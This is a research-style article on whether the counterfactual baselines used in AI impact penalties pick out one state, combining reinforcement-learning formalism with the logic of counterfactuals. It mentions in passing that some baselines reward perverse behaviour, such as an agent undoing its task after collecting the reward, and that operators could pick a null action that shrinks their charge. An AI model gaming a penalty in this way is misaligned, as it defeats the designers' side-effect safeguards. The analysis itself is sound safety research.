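# Whether counterfactual baselines for AI impact measures are uniquely defined

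## What does an impact penalty compare the agent's action with?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward, in proportion to how far the agent's action changes the world from a point of comparison called the baseline. AI safety researchers began proposing such penalties in the mid-2010s to keep agents from doing incidental damage while carrying out a task. Most proposals use a counterfactual baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Whether that description fits exactly one state depends on the logic of "would have", what causal models contain, and how each penalty defines its terms.

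### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and breaking it does not lower the reward. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain.

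Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking the vase, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible acts would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs. Researchers are therefore interested in a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

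### States, actions and the no-op

Most papers on impact penalties describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. It has five parts. S is a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the robot, a state might record the square it stands on, the position of the box and whether the vase is whole. A is the set of actions. The transition function p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the agent's action, not on earlier history. This is what "Markov" means here. The reward function r(s_t, a_t) assigns a reward to each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k.

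An agent's policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The agent is trained to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. An environment is deterministic if each action in each state has only one possible next state, and stochastic if the next state depends partly on chance, such as whether a visitor walks in.

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent has a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also assumes a no-op. In its experiments, on small grids of squares, the no-op is a fifth option alongside moving up, down, left and right.

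### Baseline and deviation

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already written the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R a penalty for impact and μ the weight of that penalty. Krakovna and colleagues took the penalty apart into two choices that a designer can make separately. One is the baseline s'_t. The other is a deviation measure d(s_t; s'_t), a number for how far the current state lies from the baseline. At every step the agent receives the total reward

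r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

where β sets the price of impact. With a suitable β, the penalty exceeds the small gain from walking through the vase and falls short of the large reward for the omelette.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s'_t = s_0. The penalty then compares the current room with the room as the robot first found it, with the vase standing, regardless of who or what has changed things since. The inaction baseline, s_t^{(0)}, is the state that would have resulted by time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that state, the robot has not moved, and the vase is whole unless somebody else broke it. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, s_t^{(t−1)}, which keeps everything the agent did before its latest action and replaces only that action with a no-op. If the robot walked up to the vase and broke it with its latest step,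 this baseline is the state in which the robot stood still instead of taking that step, and the vase survived.

A stepwise comparison on its own misses delayed damage. If the robot puts the vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls off and breaks, the baseline also includes the fall, so the comparison misses it. The remedy is to extend both branches with inaction rollouts and compare the results. An inaction rollout is the sequence of states that follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on.

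According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline rests on an assumption about what keeps the environment in good order. For the starting-state baseline, it is the initial state. For inaction, it is the processes already under way at the start, and for stepwise inaction, it is processes that keep adjusting to the agent's actions. The baselines also reward different behavior, which is sometimes perverse, such as undoing the task after receiving the reward.

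The choice of baseline can change the penalty for the same act. Suppose a visitor would have come in at step 3 and knocked the vase over, but the robot happened to be blocking the doorway. At step 5 the robot smashes the vase itself to save time. Let d be 1 if the vase is whole in the baseline and broken in the current state, and 0 otherwise. At step 5 the starting-state and stepwise baselines both contain a whole vase, so the penalty is β. In the inaction baseline the visitor broke the vase at step 3, so the penalty is 0. If β = 1 and the time saved is worth 0.5, the robot does better to go around the vase under the starting-state or stepwise penalty, but to go straight through under the inaction penalty.

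Relative reachability (RR), the deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the environment, compared with starting from the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and the penalty is larger for a hundred broken vases because far more states become unreachable. A more obvious measure, the difficulty of getting back from the current state to the baseline, is already at its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for a hundred broken vases would be no larger than for one.

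Attainable utility preservation (AUP), proposed by Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. These goals need not relate to the task, and Turner and colleagues drew them at random in their experiments. AUP penalizes the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue those goals after its action, compared with after a no-op. The baseline is therefore a set of values instead of a state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, but replaces its value functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight during operation.

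### Possible worlds and counterfactuals

Both inaction baselines depend on counterfactuals, which are sentences like "if the robot had stood still, the vase would be whole". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the philosopher David Lewis's notation for them, A □→ C, which means "if A were the case, C would be the case".

Philosophers use possible worlds to say when such a sentence is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and the actual world is one of them. A proposition can then be treated as the set of worlds in which it is true. "The vase is whole" is the set of all worlds with a whole vase. "The vase is whole and the box has moved" is a smaller set inside that one, so it is a stronger claim. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second. A state of a Markov decision process can likewise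 be treated as the set of worlds in which the environment is in that state.

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed an account in the late 1960s and early 1970s on which A □→ C is true when C holds in all the closest worlds in which A holds. (If A holds in no relevant world, the counterfactual is true by default.) For Lewis, closeness is similarity to the actual world. For example, "If someone had struck the match, it would have lit" is true of an unstruck match because, in the worlds that differ least from ours apart from the striking, the match is dry and the room has oxygen. Worlds in which someone strikes it in a vacuum are less similar to ours. This formulation assumes that some worlds are closest, and it allows several to tie. The theory's supporters disagree about whether to rule out ties, or an endless series of ever closer worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

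Supposing that something had been otherwise differs from learning that it was otherwise. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline works like the first sentence. They imagine that the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire in an unstable gas, and they use the probabilities of worlds conditional on the signal failing. In a footnote, they allow that a counterfactual supposition may be preferable for a designer who cares about what the AI causes and not about what its activation is evidence for. RR and AUP compare the action with a no-op, which is closer to a counterfactual supposition.

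### Where uniqueness can fail

In the formula for total reward, s'_{t+1} denotes a single state. The subtraction yields a definite number only if there is exactly one candidate for that state, or if all the candidates give the same deviation. This condition can fail in three places.

The trouble may begin with "doing nothing", which can mean several things. For Armstrong and Levinstein, it means that nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. For Krakovna and colleagues, it means a policy of no-ops. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the case with no agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those for the agent's actions. These cases differ because visitors have to walk round a robot that performs no-ops, but not round one that was never deployed. A sudden halt is not always passive either, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out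 with the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that outside toy environments "doing nothing is not so well defined".

Even if the designer settles on one reading, a single no-op at the present step, there may be no single outcome that would have followed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that stays put in a room while a person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. Averaging over the two possibilities cannot achieve both, so they ask for a comparison with a specific counterfactual. That is reasonable if it was already settled whether the person would hit the vase. But if the outcome depended on a chance event that never took place because the agent did something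 else, then worlds with a broken vase and worlds with a whole one may be equally close to the actual world. On Lewis's account, it is then false that the vase would have broken and also false that it would have stayed whole.

A gap in the model is different, because the world may have a definite answer that the Markov decision process leaves out. The transition function gives the probabilities of outcomes for each action separately, but it doesn't specify what a no-op would have led to on the same occasion that the agent moved. Suppose the person hits the vase with probability 0.1 whether the robot moves or stands still. If the robot's choice never affects whether the person hits the vase, the real vase and the baseline vase always match. If the two outcomes are independent, they differ with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Both possibilities are consistent with the model. If d is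 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is 0 in the first case and 0.18β in the second.

Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. Choosing between "no-op" and "never deployed" does not make the visitor's stumble less random, and a more detailed model of the room does not determine which kind of inaction the designer meant.

If the baseline isn't fixed, whoever chooses it can influence the penalty in their own favor. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this in a scheme that charges operators for their agents' effects on ledgers, databases and other external systems. The charge depends on a comparison with a null action, which the contract specifies in advance. An operator who could choose the null action after seeing the charge would pick the one that made the difference smallest.

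## Under what conditions does an action have one most specific outcome?

A theory of counterfactuals yields a set of true statements about what would have followed from the no-op, such as that the vase would be intact, that the floor would be dry, and that something would be standing on the table. It does not directly supply a baseline state. Sometimes one statement entails all the others, which makes it the natural candidate for "what would have happened otherwise", but sometimes no statement does.

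### A room with a vase and a lamp

Suppose that a robot has just knocked over a vase on its way across a room. The room also has a lamp, and a sensor switches it on or off at random whenever the robot stands still. Because the robot kept moving, the sensor never came into play. Let A be the proposition that the robot performed the no-op instead. If only the vase and the lamp matter, there are four worlds to consider in which A holds:

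- v1: the vase is intact and the lamp is on
- v2: the vase is intact and the lamp is off
- v3: the vase is broken and the lamp is on
- v4: the vase is broken and the lamp is off

A proposition about the room is a set of these worlds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions. Standing still would have spared the vase, and nothing favors one setting of the lamp over the other, so let v1 and v2 tie as the closest worlds. Then A □→ C is true exactly when C contains both v1 and v2. Four propositions pass this test:

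- {v1, v2}: the vase is intact
- {v1, v2, v3}: the vase is intact or the lamp is on
- {v1, v2, v4}: the vase is intact or the lamp is off
- {v1, v2, v3, v4}: the trivially true proposition

"The vase is intact" is a subset of the other three, so it entails them and is the most specific outcome of the no-op. It does not determine whether the lamp is on. "The lamp is on" is the set {v1, v3}, which lacks v2, and "the lamp is off" is {v2, v4}, which lacks v1. It is therefore false both that the lamp would have been on and that it would have been off.

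For an action A and a world w, let F be the family of all propositions C for which A □→ C is true at w. A most specific outcome of A at w is a member M of F that entails every member of F, that is, M ⊆ C for every C in F.

An action can have at most one most specific outcome at a given world. Suppose M and N both qualify. M entails every member of F, including N, so M ⊆ N. By the same reasoning, N ⊆ M, so M = N. Two differently worded sentences might express the same outcome, but they would be true in exactly the same worlds. The difficult question is therefore whether a most specific outcome exists.

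### When a most specific outcome exists

The answer depends on two rules of inference. Right weakening lets us infer A □→ D from A □→ C whenever C entails D. For example, if the vase would have been intact, then it would have been intact or the lamp would have been on. Agglomeration lets us combine consequents that share an antecedent. For example, if the vase would have been intact and the floor would have been dry, then both would have been the case together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* lists both rules among the minimal principles of the closest-worlds approach. It treats infinite agglomeration, which combines infinitely many consequents, as an additional, disputed principle.

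A □→ commutes with conjunction if, for any collection of propositions, their conjunction would be true under A exactly when each of them would be. The conjunction of a collection is its intersection, the set of worlds where all its propositions hold. The conjunction of the empty collection is W, the set of all worlds, because no proposition has to hold.

With right weakening in place, the central result is this. A has a most specific outcome at w if and only if, for every collection of propositions Cᵢ, whether finite, infinite or empty,

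A □→ ⋂Cᵢ is true at w ⇔ A □→ Cᵢ is true at w for every i.

No published work on impact penalties appears to state this condition. The proof needs only the definitions above.

Suppose first that A has a most specific outcome M, and take any collection of propositions Cᵢ. If every A □→ Cᵢ is true, then each Cᵢ belongs to F, so M is a subset of each Cᵢ and therefore of their intersection. Since A □→ M is true, A □→ ⋂Cᵢ is true by right weakening. Conversely, if A □→ ⋂Cᵢ is true, then every A □→ Cᵢ is true by right weakening, because the intersection entails each Cᵢ. The argument also covers the empty collection, because M is a subset of W.

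Now suppose that A □→ commutes with conjunctions of any size, and take F itself as the collection. By definition, A □→ C is true for every C in F. So A □→ ⋂F is true, and ⋂F belongs to F. An intersection is a subset of every set that goes into it, so ⋂F entails every member of F. It is the most specific outcome. (F cannot be empty, because the empty conjunction puts W into it.)

The proof also shows that we can find M by intersecting all the propositions that would be true if the action were taken. Once we know M, we can answer every question of this form about the action, since A □→ C is true exactly when M ⊆ C.

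Without right weakening, the equivalence can fail. A theory could hold that the only true consequents of the no-op are "the vase is intact and the lamp is on" and the trivially true proposition. The first entails the second, so a most specific outcome exists. But on this theory it is false that the vase would have been intact, even though it is true that the vase would have been intact and the lamp would have been on.

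Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, discusses a single rule that combines these conditions, the Consequence Principle. If C₁, C₂, … jointly imply B, then A □→ C₁, A □→ C₂, … jointly imply A □→ B. With one premise, this is right weakening. When B is the conjunction of all the premises, it is agglomeration, and when there are no premises, it gives A □→ W. If the principle holds for any number of premises, including infinitely many, it guarantees that each action has a most specific outcome.

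### Finitely many worlds

With finitely many worlds, a designer can assume much less. Right weakening, the truth of A □→ W, and agglomeration for two consequents at a time are enough. If there are n worlds, there are 2ⁿ propositions, so F has finitely many members, say C₁ to Cₖ. Agglomeration puts C₁ ∩ C₂ into F, then the intersection of that set with C₃, and so on. After k − 1 steps, the intersection of all k members is in F. In the room with the vase and the lamp, three steps lead to "the vase is intact".

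Requiring A □→ W, where W is trivially true, ensures that at least one counterfactual with the antecedent A is true. If none were, agglomeration would hold vacuously, because there would be no consequents to join, but the action would have no outcome. Anyone who accepts that A would be true if A were true can derive A □→ W from A □→ A by right weakening.

Without two-place agglomeration, an action can lack a most specific outcome even in a room this small. Suppose that A □→ C counted as true whenever C would have a chance of at least 0.8 under the no-op, and let the chances of v1, v2, v3 and v4 be 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 and 0. "The vase is intact" has a chance of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and so does "the lamp is on", so both would count as true. Their conjunction holds only in v1, with a chance of 0.7, so it would count as false. No proposition that counts as true entails both, so the no-op has no most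 specific outcome. Hannes Leitgeb has proposed that a high enough chance makes a counterfactual true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agglomeration fails on such accounts because a conjunction can have a lower chance than either conjunct.

The finite case covers the small grids in Turner and colleagues' experiments, if we ask only which state would have come next. When there are finitely many states, there are finitely many propositions about the next state, however many worlds there are, and the argument needs only those propositions.

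### Infinitely many worlds

The number of possible outcomes is infinite if the environment has a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot arm, or if the inaction rollout has no last step. Even in an environment with only two states, such a rollout could follow infinitely many sequences of states.

Suppose the vase is wobbling on the edge of a table and the robot steadies it, so it never falls. If the robot had performed the no-op, the vase would have fallen at some later step. Call the world in which it falls at step n "world n". A world resembles the actual one more the longer the vase stays up, so world 2 is closer than world 1, world 3 is closer still, and so on without end. So no world in which the robot performs the no-op is the closest to the actual one.

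Lewis's full truth condition does not require a closest world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, A □→ C is true if some world where A and C are both true is closer than any world where A is true and C is false. For the wobbling vase, C must therefore hold in every world from some step onward, so F consists of all the propositions that are false in only finitely many of these worlds.

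This family satisfies the conditions that suffice in the finite case. Adding worlds to a proposition never increases the number it leaves out, so right weakening holds. If two propositions each leave out finitely many worlds, so does their conjunction. The trivially true proposition leaves out none. But for every n, "the vase does not fall at step n" is in F, and the conjunction of all these propositions holds in none of the worlds. F has no most specific member, because removing a world from any member gives a stronger proposition that is still in F.

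The simpler rule, on which C must hold in all the closest worlds where A holds, gives a different result. Here there are no closest worlds where A holds, so every counterfactual with A as its antecedent is true, whatever its consequent. Lewis points out that this is absurd. A most specific outcome does exist, but it is the empty set, the proposition that is true in no world.

The same gap appears in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Kripke models give each world a set of accessible worlds, and a proposition is necessary if it holds in all of them. Neighborhood models, which are more general, give each world a family of propositions. *Neighborhood and algebraic models for predicate modal logics with $\omega$-rules* (2025) recovers the accessible worlds of a Kripke model by intersecting this family, just as the proof above recovers M. But *Neighborhood Contingency Logic*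 (2018), which studies a logic of what is contingent, shows that some of its neighborhood models have no equivalent Kripke model, because their families need not be closed under infinite intersections.

Infinite agglomeration also may not guarantee a most specific outcome if it covers only consequents in a numbered list C₁, C₂, C₃, …. Suppose that under the no-op a marble would come to rest at a random point on a one-meter track, with every point equally likely. Suppose also that A □→ C is true only if C would have a chance of 1, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alan Hájek. If every proposition in a numbered list has chance 1, so does their conjunction, so infinite agglomeration holds for lists. But each single point has chance 0, so for every point x, the marble would not have stopped at x, even though it would have stopped somewhere. Again there is no most specific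 outcome, because removing one more point from any member of F leaves its chance at 1.

This happens because the points on the track are too numerous to list. If the worlds can be put in a numbered list, agglomeration for lists is enough. For each world outside the intersection of F, we can pick one member of F that excludes it. Those members form a list, and their conjunction is the intersection of F.

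### One outcome or one world

A most specific outcome need not be a single complete world. In the room with the vase and the lamp, it contains two. It is a single world only if two further conditions hold. The first is consistency, which means A □→ ∅ is false, where ∅ is the impossible proposition. The second is conditional excluded middle, which means that for every C, either A □→ C or A □→ not-C is true.

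Suppose M exists. Consistency holds exactly when M contains at least one world, because ∅ belongs to F only if M ⊆ ∅. Conditional excluded middle holds exactly when M contains at most one world. If M contains two worlds u and v, let C be {u}. Then M is not a subset of C, because it contains v, or of not-C, because it contains u, so both counterfactuals are false. If M contains only one world, that world is in either C or not-C, so one of the two counterfactuals is true. If M is empty, both are true. In the example, conditional excluded middle fails for the lamp. The 16 propositions form eight pairs of a proposition and its negation, and the most specific outcome decides only four of these pairs.

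Conditional excluded middle does not guarantee a most specific outcome when there are infinitely many worlds. In the case of the wobbling vase, we can enlarge the family F until it contains exactly one of C and not-C for every C. The axiom of choice implies that such a family exists, but the proof does not show how to construct one. The enlarged family would settle every question about when the vase would have fallen, such as whether the number of the step would have been even or a multiple of three. Yet it would still be true of each particular step that the vase would not have fallen then. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches conditional excluded middle with the absence of ties only on the assumption that there are closest worlds.

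Some kinds of model rule out both ties and endless sequences. Halpern (2018) notes in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* that the equations of a causal model without feedback have exactly one solution once the background variables are fixed.

A penalty can have a definite value even if the outcome is not a single world. Suppose the vase is now broken and the lamp is on. If the deviation measure d counts only changes to the vase, it equals 1 whether the baseline is v1 or v2, and the penalty is β. If d counts every feature that differs, it equals 1 for v1 and 2 for v2, so the penalty could be β or 2β. The penalty is always definite when all the worlds in M have the same environment state, even if they differ in details that the state leaves out.

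### Filters and ultrafilters

Mathematicians have names for families of sets that obey these rules. The definitions of a filter and an ultrafilter in this table follow Pacuit's *Neighborhood Semantics, Lecture 2*.

| Family F | What it satisfies | What follows for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | It contains W and obeys right weakening and two-place agglomeration | Any finite batch of true consequents has a true conjunction, but there may be no most specific outcome |
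| Principal filter | It is a filter that obeys agglomeration for collections of any size | A most specific outcome exists, but it may leave questions open |
| Ultrafilter | It is a filter that leaves out ∅ and contains C or not-C for every C | Every yes-or-no question has an answer, but there may be no most specific outcome |
| Principal ultrafilter | It is both a principal filter and an ultrafilter | The most specific outcome is one complete world |

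Pacuit calls the intersection of a family its core, and calls a family "augmented" if it satisfies right weakening and contains its core. An augmented family is the same thing as a principal filter, and its core is the most specific outcome.

A filter can be principal without being an ultrafilter, as with the lamp, and an ultrafilter need not be principal, as with the enlarged family for the wobbling vase. With finitely many worlds, every filter is principal, so the only remaining distinction is whether the core is a single world. The four worlds in the room give 16 filters, one for each possible core, and only four of them have a single world as their core.

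### Selection functions

Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals uses a selection function f. The function takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a set of worlds f(A, w), usually understood as the worlds where A holds that are closest to w. The counterfactual A □→ C is true at w exactly when C holds in every world in f(A, w).

With a selection function f, "if A were the case, C would be" is true at world w exactly when f(A, w) ⊆ C. This is the same test as M ⊆ C, so f(A, w) is the most specific outcome M. In *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025) start with a finite set of worlds and a selection function that need not meet any conditions, and show that, for a fixed antecedent, "if A were the case, … would be" behaves like an ordinary necessity operator. Conversely, if every action has a most specific outcome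 at every world and right weakening holds, setting f(A, w) = M gives a selection function that reproduces all the counterfactuals. A researcher who defines a baseline with a selection function therefore assumes that a most specific outcome exists.

The finer distinctions then become conditions on f. In the finite setting of Flaminio and colleagues, f never returns the empty set for a possible antecedent exactly when no such antecedent leads to both C and not-C. It returns at most one world exactly when conditional excluded middle holds. It returns exactly one world when "would" and "might" coincide. Here, "C might be the case" means that it is false that not-C would be the case. "Would" and "might" differ in the room with the vase and the lamp, because the lamp might have been on and might have been off, but it is not true that it would have been on or that it would have been off.

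*Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable* (Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss, 2026) lists the conditions that Stalnaker places on f. One of them, success, ensures that A holds in every world that f returns, so the outcome of the no-op never includes a world in which the robot moved. Another, centering, ensures that if A is true at w, then w is among the worlds that f returns. Since Stalnaker also allows at most one world, f then returns only w. The action that the robot took therefore has a single outcome, the actual world. On this account, any doubt about the size of the penalty comes from the no-op, which the robot did not perform.

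An action can also have a most specific outcome that no sentence states. Kocurek's *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?* distinguishes selection functions that take propositions from those that take sentences, because with infinitely many worlds there are more propositions than sentences to express them. Kocurek discusses antecedents, but the same shortage affects consequents. The intersection of F may be a set of worlds that no finite sentence describes. If F contains only propositions that some sentence expresses, it leaves out that set, and there may be no strongest sentence about what would have happened. This problem does not arise when states consist of finitely many variables with finitely many values, since a finite list can describe any set of those states.

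## Do counterfactuals meet these conditions?

Philosophers who work on counterfactuals disagree about the rules that a most specific outcome depends on. Nearly all accept right weakening. Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories both support agglomeration for two consequents, but Lewis's does not support it for infinitely many. Only Stalnaker's supports conditional excluded middle, the rule that reduces the outcome to a single world. Theories that define truth in terms of chance differ from one another in other ways.

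### Agglomeration for two consequents

Two-place agglomeration follows directly from Stalnaker's account. If the vase is whole in the closest world where the robot stands still, and the floor is dry in that same world, then both are true there.

Lewis's account doesn't assume that there is a closest A-world (a world where A holds), so the argument needs one more step. Suppose that A is possible and that A □→ B is true. Then there is an A-world x such that B holds in every A-world at least as close as x. If A □→ C is also true, there is a corresponding A-world y for C. Both B and C then hold in every A-world at least as close as the closer of x and y. The same step works for any finite number of consequents, but not for infinitely many, because an infinite list of worlds x₁, x₂, x₃, … may have no closest member.

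If truth only requires a high chance, even two-place agglomeration fails, as it did with the threshold of 0.8. A higher threshold does not help. Suppose organizers cancel a lottery that would have had 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and suppose A □→ C counts as true if C would have had a chance of at least 0.99. Each ticket would have had a 0.999 chance of losing, so it is true of each ticket that it would have lost, but false that they would all have lost. Agglomeration already fails at the eleventh ticket. "The first ten tickets would all have lost" has a chance of exactly 0.99 and "ticket 11 would have lost" has a chance of 0.999, so both count as true, but their conjunction has a chance of only 0.989.

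This lottery has no most specific outcome. For any ten tickets, it is true that the winner would have been one of the other 990, and no stronger claim about the winner is true. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ claims of this kind, and none entails another.

Raising the threshold to 1 solves the problem for countable collections of consequents but not for uncountable ones, as the marble on the one-meter track showed. *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* (Bacon, 2020) explains why a better probability measure would not help. If every conjunction of propositions with chance 1 also had chance 1, whatever its size, all the probability would have to come from a countable set of worlds.

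With finitely many states, a threshold of 1 does give the no-op a most specific outcome, which is the set of all next states s' for which p(s' | s, no-op) is greater than 0. But if a learned model of the room gives every state some tiny probability, that set is the whole of S, and the designer learns nothing from it.

Leitgeb's theory is more careful than a bare threshold. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb 2012) allows "if A, then B" to be true even if B fails in some relevant A-worlds, as long as such exceptions are not too widespread. The chance of B given A must be "very high", which in *Part B* (2012) can mean equal to 1, close to 1 with "close" left vague, or at least 1 − α for some fixed α of at most ½. Leitgeb uses "truth" for the first two readings and only "approximate truth" for the third. The theory's logic is Lewis's system V, which includes two-place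 agglomeration. The cancelled lottery, however, is a case of approximate truth with α = 0.01, and the conjunction of approximately true counterfactuals can fail to be even approximately true.

System V lacks centering, the rule that if the agent took an action, what would happen given that action is what did happen. Suppose the robot nudges the vase, which has a chance of 1 of staying upright, but it falls anyway. "If the robot nudged the vase, it would stay upright" is still true. The most specific outcome of an action can therefore exclude the actual world. Leitgeb points out that this cannot happen if both the action and its result are past at the time from which we assess the chances, because past events have a chance of 0 or 1. A penalty calculated after the step would meet that condition.

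### A lottery paradox without agglomeration

Giving up agglomeration does not rid a chance-based theory of lottery paradoxes. Leitgeb (2014), in *A Lottery Paradox for Counterfactuals Without Agglomeration*, derives a contradiction without ever joining two consequents. A television lottery has a million tickets. The host has a car accident on the way to the studio, and the station cancels the show. Leitgeb makes five assumptions:

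- If the host had arrived, the lottery would have taken place.
- The lottery takes place exactly when some ticket wins, and there is at least one ticket, say ticket i, of which it is false that it would have lost.
- A few rules of Lewis's logic are valid, including right weakening and rational monotonicity.
- If A □→ C is true, the chance of C given A is greater than ½.
- Even with the host in the studio, something else might have stopped the lottery, and the chance of that was at least as great as the chance that any particular ticket would win.

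Rational monotonicity is the principle that if A □→ C is true and A □→ not-B is false, then (A and B) □→ C is true. In other words, if a supposition does not rule something out, we can add it to the supposition and keep the old consequences.

The host's arrival does not rule out a win for ticket i, so it does not rule out the weaker claim that either ticket i wins or there is no lottery. By rational monotonicity, if the host had arrived and either ticket i had won or there had been no lottery, then the lottery would have taken place. By the fourth assumption, the chance of a lottery under that supposition is greater than ½. But under that supposition the lottery takes place only if ticket i wins, and the fifth assumption puts the chance of that at no more than ½, which is a contradiction. If the chance of some other cancellation is 1 in 1,000, for example, the chance that ticket i won under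 that supposition is only about 0.001.

In Henry Kyburg's older lottery paradox, a person who believes whatever is probable enough will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that some ticket will win. Kyburg denied that we should believe the conjunction of everything we believe, but this does not help here because the new argument does not use conjunction. Leitgeb concludes that what counts as a proposition depends on context, so each assumption is true in some context, but they are not all true in the same one. If so, an action has a most specific outcome only relative to a context, because the context determines which propositions there are to choose from.

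### Suppositions with no closest world

Lewis's best-known argument against the limit assumption involves a line that is exactly one inch long. Suppose it had been longer. A length of 1.1 inches is closer to the actual length than 1.2 inches, 1.01 inches is closer still, and there is no shortest length above one inch. On Lewis's truth condition, the line would then have been longer than an inch, but also shorter than 1.1 inches, shorter than 1.01 inches, and so on for every length above one inch. Each of these counterfactuals is true, but their consequents cannot all be true together, so infinite agglomeration fails.

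Stalnaker replied that if every difference in length matters in a conversation, it is inappropriate to suppose that the line had been longer than an inch, just as it is inappropriate to speak of "the shortest line longer than one inch". The selection function is undefined for that antecedent. Kocurek finds this unconvincing because, even when every difference matters, we can sensibly say, "If the line were more than an inch long, it would be too long for our purposes." That is a natural way to say that every difference matters.

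Something similar can happen with an AI agent. Suppose an agent runs forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had shut down at some step and stayed off. Call the history in which it shuts down at step n "history n". History n differs from the actual history at step n and every later step. History n + 1 differs at the same steps except step n. If fewer differences make a history closer, then a history with a later shutdown is always closer, and no history is closest. On Lewis's account, if the agent had shut down at some step, it would still have been running at step 1,000, and the same is true for every other step.

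In this example, the limit assumption fails for an antecedent that is easy to express, "the agent is off at some step". In linear temporal logic, which computer scientists use to describe infinite sequences of states, or traces, this antecedent is the short formula F off, where F means "at some point from now on". The example therefore undermines a possible defense of the assumption, noted by Kocurek, that it fails only for propositions that no sentence expresses.

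Whether there is a closest history depends on how we measure the differences. Suppose we weight a difference at step k by γᵏ, as a discount factor does for rewards. The total difference for history n is then γⁿ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is about 3.5 for a shutdown at step 10 and about 0.05 for one at step 50. The total keeps shrinking toward 0 as the shutdown gets later, so there is still no closest history. If we count differences without weighting them, every history has infinitely many, so they all tie. A most specific outcome then exists, but it is only that the agent would have shut down at some step. If we ignore everything after step T, the closest history is the one in which the agent shuts down at step T, which is unique only because we chose to stop counting there.

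The no-op in an impact penalty replaces the action at one particular step, which makes it more specific than "the agent shuts down at some step". Supposing a no-op therefore does not create an endless series, but its consequences still can, as with the wobbling vase, if the inaction rollout has no last step or the environment contains a continuous quantity.

### Arguments for infinite agglomeration

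Bacon shows that in any theory that ranks worlds by closeness, infinite agglomeration for numbered lists is equivalent to the limit assumption. If there is an endless series of closer and closer worlds, we can let A be the proposition that one of them is actual. Agglomeration then fails as it did for the wobbling vase. If there is no such series, A □→ C is true exactly when C holds in all the closest A-worlds, and agglomeration follows.

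So if agglomeration for lists holds in a theory of this kind, every action has a most specific outcome, however many worlds there are. The marble on the track had none because that example used chance rather than closeness.

The argument for infinite agglomeration extends the argument for the finite rule. If it had rained, I would have got wet. If it had rained, I would have got cold. It follows that if it had rained, I would have got wet and cold. Kit Fine, following John Pollock, argues that this inference is valid because whatever follows logically from the consequences of a supposition is also a consequence of it. That reason applies equally to infinitely many consequences.

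Bacon adds an argument from probability. If each of B₁, B₂, B₃, … has probability 1 given A, then so does their conjunction. But Lewis's line example makes it hard to believe that there is always a closest world. Bacon accepts both points and concludes that it is a mistake to define counterfactuals by closeness.

### Infinitely many gods

An old puzzle puts more pressure on these rules. José Benardete imagined in 1964 that a man sets out to walk a mile, while infinitely many gods wait to stop him. One god will build a wall at the half-mile mark if he passes the quarter-mile mark. Another will build a wall at the quarter-mile mark if he passes the eighth-mile mark, and so on without end. Fine devised a related puzzle about infinitely many balls balanced on a slope, and Bacon applies a version of Fine's argument to the gods:

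1. If the man had passed the quarter-mile mark, he would not have passed the half-mile mark.
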